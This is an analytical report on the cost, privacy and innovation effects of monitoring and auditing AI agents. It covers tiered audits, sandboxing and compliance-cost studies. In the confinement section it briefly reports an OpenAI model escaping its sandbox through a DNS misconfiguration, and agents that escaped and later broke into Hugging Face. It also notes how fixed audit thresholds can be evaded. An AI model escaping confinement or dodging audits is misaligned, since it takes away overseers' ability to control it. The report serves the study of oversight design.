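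The 1% cost may not apply to monitoring an agent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first version, based its cost estimate on the length of 1,000 sampled exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot. An agent's trace can be far longer, and a monitor may have to read much of it to judge a single payment. The task also differs, because the classifiers look for people misusing the model rather than for an agent breaking its deployer's rules. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI now monitors all external use of its Astra model that involves tools, and describes the computing cost as significant.

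The manufacturer couldn't install a probe anyway, because it has no access to the model's internals. But it can run an even cheaper first check, using a few lines of code to pick out the tool calls that move money, so the expensive monitor only has to run on those.

A cheap first check will miss some violations, and random audits can help estimate how many. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI uses probes as a first check, then sends a random 5% of the unflagged activity to a second monitor. If that sample contained three real problems, the best estimate for all the unflagged activity would be about 60. OpenAI's most sensitive work, including its frontier training runs, goes straight to the second monitor.

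### Delay, storage and reviewers' time

Some automatic checks, such as the Aegis gate and ProbGuard's precomputed lookups, took only milliseconds. Reviews by people, and some automatic ones, take much longer. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic review of its internal coding agents arrived about 30 minutes after a session, and that people at Anthropic got through roughly 30 summaries a week. Other staff might already have accepted an agent's code by the time a review arrives.

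Working hours add to the delay. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), OpenAI's alerts to human responders outside frontier training ran only during office hours as of late October. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. A purchasing agent that works all weekend needs either a reviewer on call or a gate that holds large payments until Monday.

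Storing a record of only an agent's actions costs little. Traces in Rhodes and Kang's prototype took up about a kilobyte each, so a million would fit on a phone. Storage gets expensive when a deployer also keeps every document, web page and step of reasoning. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging everything would be impractical for a bank whose agents check new customers, and the bank would still lack the records that other companies hold.

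Searching a huge archive can cost more than storing it. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day in October to search 50 petabytes of records for unintended actions by its agents. METR's investigation was much smaller but also strained OpenAI's systems. The team had to ask OpenAI to raise the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*).

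These bills are for emergency investigations at one of the largest developers, so they can't show what routine auditing costs an ordinary company, let alone whether it slows innovation across an industry. But they suggest that a deployer should decide in advance which records it will need to search.

### Monitoring by risk

Srikumar and Nguyen think companies should monitor agents most closely where a failure would do the most damage. An agent that checks loan applications for compliance needs much closer attention than one that summarises meetings. They complain that companies now choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets. They also want companies to log selectively. Network engineers learned to do this when traffic outgrew their tools, and may record only one packet of data in a thousand.

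Human attention is limited, which is a good reason to monitor by risk. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff at security operations centres, who face thousands of alerts a day. For the purchasing agent, monitoring by risk might mean checking every payment above $10,000 before it goes out, auditing a random 5% of smaller ones, and rarely checking exchange-rate queries.

Tiered auditing is risky because an activity can be put in the wrong tier. Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of part of its traffic, and that the incidents in its security tests happened in that part. People who know a fixed threshold can also stay below it, as with two payments of $6,200. Companies should therefore review a meaningful random sample from every tier, and move an activity to a more closely audited tier when the sample reveals a problem.

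### Confining agents instead

Some engineers would rather confine agents than watch them. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what software can reach, works before any harm occurs, collects no personal data and doesn't need anyone to read alerts at night. If the purchasing agent can pay only accounts already in the supplier database, up to a daily limit set at the bank, nobody has to check whether it has paid a stranger. In Gans and Holden's terms, good confinement can lower the gain from a violation or remove a way of hiding it, and a higher audit rate can do neither.

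An incident in September supports Srikumar and Nguyen's July reply that constraints stop only the failures somebody predicted. During training, one of OpenAI's models used a configuration mistake in DNS, the internet's address system, to get out of its sandbox. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Without the monitors, OpenAI might not have known that the sandbox had failed.

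OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying this attack.

Confinement and monitoring are only partly alternatives, because a deployer can use both. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats advance limits on an agent, live monitoring and later audits as separate practices, each necessary and each with its own weaknesses. OpenAI likewise uses sandboxes, blocking and monitoring together. Once a deployer has removed the powers an agent doesn't need, it should monitor how the agent uses the rest and whether the confinement holds.

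### The privacy cost of detailed logs

Monitoring creates a privacy risk that confinement mostly avoids, and the risk often falls on people outside the company. Anyone who steals the log gets all the data in it at once. A full trace of the purchasing agent contains suppliers' bank details and the finance manager's emails. If the agent also answers customers, the trace may include their complaints and home addresses.

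Srikumar and Nguyen want any shared format for traces to settle from the start what companies log, who can see it and how long they keep it. A company can keep less data and still be auditable if it decides what to keep based on the questions an auditor will ask. An auditor checking the approval rule, for example, doesn't need the manager's remarks about a colleague in the approval email. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a teaching text, includes a related exercise in which students must answer eight questions about a single request from its trace alone.

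Shorter storage also protects people, but it risks losing evidence that nobody has looked for yet. The company could delete most text after a few weeks, keep the bare record of actions for longer, and suspend deletion when somebody reports a problem.

Replacing the names in a log with fingerprints protects them less than it seems to, because anyone with a list of customers can compute each name's fingerprint and look for it in the log. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this, as long as the auditor or some other party keeps the key from the people who read the log.

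Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks its hash chain, which makes it hard to honour a customer's right to erasure. The usual solution is to store the personal text elsewhere and put only a fingerprint, computed from the text and a random secret, in the chain. The company can then delete the text and the secret without breaking the chain. An auditor can still see that an entry existed but can no longer read it.

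Outside assessors can also examine records without taking them away. When METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring last summer, the two used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This arrangement protected OpenAI's secrets as well as people's privacy. OpenAI could also redact the public summary, and the assessors were not free to disclose what it had removed.

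Secure computation could give the company less control over the result. The auditor's program would run on the encrypted log and return only an agreed answer, such as the number of payments without approval. MINT Research reports that the secure part of one evaluation, on a confidential biosecurity test, took just over a minute. Searching years of traces would take longer, and the auditor would still need a separate way to check that the log was complete.

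Random audits also limit how many customer messages people read. If a person reads only 5% of the traces, the messages in the other 95% stay unread unless a monitor flags them. The company still has to store all the messages until it chooses which traces to audit, because an agent that knew which records would be deleted would know when nobody could check its actions.

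## Evidence on innovation: whether outside oversight slows development

Critics of mandatory audits think that paying for audits keeps companies from building some products, and that this loss is larger than the cost of the audits themselves. It is also harder to measure, because a deployer can add up what its audits cost but nobody can list the products that were never built. Most of these critics are writing about laws for frontier developers, not checks on a purchasing agent, but much of their reasoning applies to both.

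### What the critics argue

NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) is testimony against the Illinois audit requirement, written in May by Amy Bos, a vice president of the trade association. She first argues that spending on auditors and compliance staff leaves developers less money to make their models more capable or safer. She says start-ups suffer most because large companies can absorb the cost more easily. She also says investors put their money elsewhere because they can't predict the cost of a duty that nobody has defined.

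The time audits take may matter more than what they cost. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* is a letter from trade groups and think tanks opposing an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which included annual independent audits. The signatories argue that developers improve AI by testing and refining it quickly, and that reviews before each release would interrupt this. A company that updates its agent every two weeks releases 26 updates a year. If an outsider had to approve each update, and approvals ran one after another and took nine weeks each, about as long as METR's spring report took, the company could release only about six. Its customers would wait longer for security fixes as well as new features.

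The critics also object to the standards that auditors would apply. Bos points out that the Illinois bill required "generally accepted auditing standards" for frontier safety when none existed, and that nobody licensed auditors to apply them. She asks how an auditor could certify "meaningful" human oversight if the law doesn't define it. The signatories of the New York letter worry instead that fixed checklists will soon be out of date. If a legislature had adopted a test of chatbot answers in 2023, an agent could pass it today without anyone checking the payments it makes.

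NetChoice also signed that letter. The two complaints are compatible, but together they leave legislators few options, because a precise standard may lock in a poor method and a vague one gives auditors nothing definite to check.

Neither document mentions trade secrets, though companies have reason to worry about them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let outside verifiers see the largest developers' unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An assessor who works for several rivals might unintentionally carry an idea from one to another, and each extra copy of a confidential file increases the risk of theft. Deployers have secrets too, since a competitor who saw the purchasing agent's traces would learn what the manufacturer pays for steel fittings.

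Finally, critics warn that oversight will benefit competitors elsewhere. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that getting AI policy wrong could damage American competitiveness and national security. Free State Foundation (2026) predicts that burdensome compliance costs would make even established American developers' products fall behind those from other countries. Bos expects researchers and companies to leave Illinois for other states.

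Her prediction is hard to reconcile with another complaint in the New York letter, that the RAISE bill would apply to developers wherever they were. A developer can't escape such a law by moving to Texas, but it could still lose business to a foreign competitor in markets where the law doesn't apply.

### What they would do instead

The signatories of the New York letter would prefer governments to act against specific misuses of AI, enforce existing laws and encourage good industry practice. A developer whose products harm nobody would then pay almost nothing. But the injured party would need evidence, which is a weakness of any action taken after the event.

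Liability gives developers a financial reason to be careful and lets them decide how. But the signatories don't want much of it either. They object to holding developers responsible for misuse by others, which they compare to blaming a carmaker for every accident.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to auditors chosen by the developer. Such auditors have a reason to please the developer, while an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Insurance would suit common and fairly small losses, such as misdirected payments. But the insurer would still need to know how often the agent misdirects payments, and would probably ask to see the traces. So insurance may change who demands the audit without removing the need for one. Insurers would also find it difficult to price catastrophes that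 have never happened.

Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a voluntary, private certification scheme. An independent verification organisation would give companies a seal of approval, which a state could reward with some protection from lawsuits. That protection is troubling because if a certified agent lost the supplier's money, the certificate might also weaken the supplier's claim.

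### The case that audits help

Supporters of outside oversight reply that distrust slows innovation too. Brundage and colleagues, who wrote the leading proposal for outside audits of frontier developers, argue that the lack of rigorous scrutiny keeps companies from using AI confidently where mistakes could do serious harm. A bank that can't tell a careful agent from a careless one may let neither handle its payments, so the careful agent's developer earns nothing from the extra work. Credible audits would help unknown companies most, because banks already know roughly what to expect from the famous ones.

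Shared methods could also save small firms money. Suppose a start-up sells agents to 20 banks and spends 100 hours answering each bank's questions, or 2,000 hours in all. If one audit takes 400 hours and 15 of the banks accept it in place of their own questions, the total falls to 900 hours. If only two banks accept it, the total rises to 2,200. The benefit depends on buyers trusting the audit enough to drop their own checks.

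Some businesses make a similar argument. CIPL's *Agentic AI* (2025) presents accountability as enabling responsible innovation. A law firm and more than 85 companies support CIPL, which is a think tank.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law, where they could become frozen. Under the bill, the government would license independent organisations to judge whether each very large developer's safety framework was adequate. Fathom, which also supports the bill, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods over time. But verifiers might also compete to be lenient, since each developer would hire its own. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke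 their accreditation.

Bos's complaint about missing standards is somewhat weaker now than it was in May. MLex (2026) reports that California's governor approved two bills in September that set up a framework for third-party AI audits. But Illinois developers will need tested audit methods and trained auditors by 2028, and a framework doesn't provide either by itself. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

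They answer the objection about trade secrets better, by pointing out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. An AI company could let only part of the audit team read its most sensitive documents, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The double-blind test of Google's model suggests that software can reduce the exposure further, although that pilot still relied on trust. An auditor of the purchasing agent wouldn't need the model's weights.

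The two camps overlap more than is apparent from their documents. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation and Lauren Wagner of the Abundance Institute, both of which usually favour light regulation, helped write the frontier audit proposal. According to the paper, authorship doesn't mean endorsing every claim and doesn't commit an author's employer. Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, signed the New York letter in a personal capacity, so the institute's name appears on both documents although it has endorsed neither.

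### Estimates of compliance costs

California has published detailed cost estimates for mandatory cybersecurity audits. These aren't AI audits, but they similarly require an independent auditor to examine a company's controls every year. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) calculates the cost per firm by multiplying an estimated number of hours by an hourly rate. The last column of the table applies the result to three invented firms.

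| Annual revenue | First-year cost of an audit | Share of an example firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | $56,250 | 0.11% at $50 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $150,000 | 0.03% at $500 million |
| Over $1 billion | $362,500 | 0.007% at $5 billion |

Relative to revenue, the audit costs the smallest of these firms about 15 times as much as the largest. If the estimates are even roughly correct, the critics are right that compliance costs weigh more on small companies. The first-year total for about 25,000 firms is roughly $2.05 billion, and firms with less than $100 million in revenue would pay almost half of it.

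Several inputs are educated guesses. Behnke and colleagues assume that later audits will cost 15% to 30% as much as the first, and that firms already using a recognised security framework will save 30%. They estimated how many firms use one from conversations with industry experts. In their economic simulation of the whole package of privacy rules, investment first falls by about $31 billion. The fall later reverses as companies lose less to cybercrime, but this depends on the assumption that the rules will reduce cybercrime.

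When California's privacy agency narrowed the rules in May 2025, its ten-year cost estimate fell by about half, from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that the agency also projects $282 billion in benefits, mostly from less crime. That is nearly 60 times the cost, so the projection deserves at least as much scepticism as the critics' figures.

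Critics' cost estimates are higher and come partly from chatbots. For *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) told three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours each firm would need to comply in the first year.

| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
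| California rules on automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Proposed federal reporting on advanced AI | 333 | 280 | 380–1,140 |

Rinehart concludes that officials underestimate the burden. His point about wages is fair, because a small firm may have to hire a consultant. A risk assessment would cost $17,760 at $148 an hour, compared with $6,768 at the official rate of $56.40. But the chatbots' estimates were not based on time sheets from real companies, and ChatGPT's first-year figures are often below the official ones. The three chatbots' estimates are more consistent in putting costs in later years above what California expects.

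Rinehart's ten-year totals also seem to be about ten times too high. He puts the official cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. The official figures are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each year after, which add up to $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion even before discounting. His figure of $18 billion to $28 billion for the automated-decision rules has the same problem, since it is well above the agency's original ten-year estimate for the entire package.

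In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) again used chatbots to estimate compliance time, for the early RAISE bill, and reports a range of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. Even at $290 an hour, the highest auditor's rate in the California study, 2,810 hours would cost about $815,000. The bill targeted models that cost at least $100 million to train, so this is less than 1% of the cost of training one model. The auditor's fee might be extra. Rinehart also writes approvingly that leading companies are developing their own real-time monitoring, so his objection is to the legal mandate.

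Cost estimates get less useful as the rules get broader. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* uses four language models to estimate that a California bill, AB 1018, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. The total for the economy runs from billions to low trillions of dollars, a range too wide to help a legislator decide on the bill.

These estimates all cover compliance costs, and none measures how many products companies delay or abandon. They also don't support the claim that start-ups would bear the direct cost of the Illinois audits. Cooley explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the audits apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. The New York letter mentions more than 2,000 AI start-ups in the state. Hardly any of them could afford to train a $100 million model, but the bill also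 covered some models built on top of such systems. The version New York enacted doesn't require an annual audit.

### Apps after the GDPR

The most alarming evidence on innovation comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Around the time the GDPR took effect in May 2018, over a third of the available apps disappeared, and new arrivals fell by 47.2%.

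Many apps are no great loss, but developers can't tell in advance which ones people will want. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues used these figures to model how people choose apps and when developers launch them, and they estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps, not counting privacy gains that users don't notice.

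Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) doubt that the GDPR caused most of the app disappearances. Google was removing outdated and poor-quality apps at the time. On one day in March, almost two months before the law applied, the Play Store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store, which had been removing old apps all along, showed no comparable drop.

This seriously weakens the finding about apps that disappeared, but it affects the finding about new apps less. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But Apple's developers also had to follow the GDPR, so neither store shows what would have happened without the law.

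Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. More than a third said they didn't know the law's details well enough, which supports Bos's complaint about unclear rules. The survey missed developers who had already given up, but respondents may have blamed the law for apps that were failing anyway.

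The app study's results don't apply well to audits of the largest AI developers. The GDPR restricted the use of personal data, which many apps relied on to sell advertising, and 38% of the surveyed developers who earned money from ads reported a fall in revenue. An audit costs money but doesn't take away a source of income. The GDPR also applies to even the smallest developers, such as a student with one app. A law requiring an outside audit of every agent, however small, would resemble the GDPR much more closely, and the study is a good reason to be wary of such a law.

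### French firms just below 50 employees

In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and take on several other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to study how regulation affects patenting.

The researchers found that the share of innovative firms drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, so the researchers also examined how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms usually innovate more when this happens, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because they didn't want to grow and take on the duties that start at 50 employees.

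Using a model of the French economy, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%. The drop below the threshold is direct evidence, but the 5.7% estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about how firms compete and grow.

The loss was limited to incremental patents. A firm that was going to cross the threshold anyway preferred an innovation big enough to make the extra duties worthwhile. This somewhat supports the worry that regulation discourages the small, frequent improvements AI developers rely on.

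The $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois could have a similar effect. For a developer just above it with a 10% profit margin, or about $50 million in profit, a moderately deep audit costing $1 million would take 2% of profit, close to the French figure. A developer with $10 billion in revenue and the same margin would lose only 0.1%. But a company whose revenue doubles every year has little reason to hold it at $490 million. An audit might also help a developer win customers, whereas French labour duties offer a firm's customers nothing.

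### Audited accounts and the cost of borrowing

Financial audits provide the closest test of whether outside checks can pay for themselves. Private US companies generally don't need audits, so researchers can compare audited companies with unaudited ones. In *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, Minnis (2010) found that audited firms paid 0.64 percentage points less interest, which saves $12,800 a year on a $2 million loan.

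He also found a plausible reason, which is that the profits in audited accounts predicted the next year's cash flow better, and lenders gave those accounts more weight when setting the interest rate. Small firms gained more than large ones, probably because they had less accounting expertise. Critics expect the opposite pattern. However, a lower interest rate doesn't prove that the saving exceeds the auditor's fee.

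The firms chose whether to have an audit, and better-run firms may have been more likely to choose one. Minnis tried to correct for this by using differences between state regulations that affect auditing but shouldn't directly affect interest rates, and by matching similar firms, but neither method can rule out every hidden difference between audited and unaudited firms.

A newer study found the reverse. Ichev, Koren and colleagues (2026), in *Cost of debt for private firms revisited*, examined 7,420 small private firms between 2006 and 2022 and found that those with voluntary audits paid interest rates about 1.7 percentage points higher. They attribute this to risky firms using audits to get loans they might otherwise have been refused. An audit could therefore help a firm even if the firm pays a higher rate.

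Voluntary AI audits would create the same problem. If mainly the start-ups that buyers trust least pay for audits, audited agents might sell worse than unaudited ones even if each audit helped sales.

Companies have less control over who inspects their auditors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (2015) describes a study that used American inspections of foreign auditors to test the effect of more credible accounts. Companies whose auditors were inspected raised more money and invested more. Brundage and colleagues want their "auditor of auditors" to resemble the American body that does these inspections.

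Lenders have long experience with audited accounts and can judge their accuracy from a borrower's later cash flow. Buyers of AI agents have neither advantage yet. The loan studies make it plausible that audits could encourage adoption, but we can't use them to estimate how many buyers an AI audit would persuade.

### What companies using agents can tell us so far

Surveys of companies that deploy agents could test the claim about cautious buyers more directly. Deloitte found a gap between companies' plans for agents and their governance of them, which suggests that many will adopt agents without waiting for better oversight. That finding doesn't show how many others are holding back, or whether an outside audit would change their minds.

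CIPL's report collects examples from companies that build or use agents. One of them, HCLTech, which also supported the report, says its AI platform speeds up software testing by 35% to 50%. This is evidence of how much time automation may save, but the figure doesn't come from a comparison of audited and unaudited agents, so it doesn't show whether oversight slows development.

None of these studies measures the effect of real-time agent auditing on innovation. Critics have reasonable evidence that costly rules can discourage small firms and new products, but they go well beyond it when they claim that audits limited to the largest developers will drive out start-ups or let other countries take the lead. Supporters also go beyond their evidence when they promise that audits will speed up adoption, since even the studies of bank loans have conflicting results.

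The effect will probably also depend on the kind of oversight. An automatic check that adds milliseconds to a payment doesn't delay the next version of the agent, but a nine-week approval before every update would. A company that sells purchasing agents could reasonably support the automatic check and still oppose the approval requirement.
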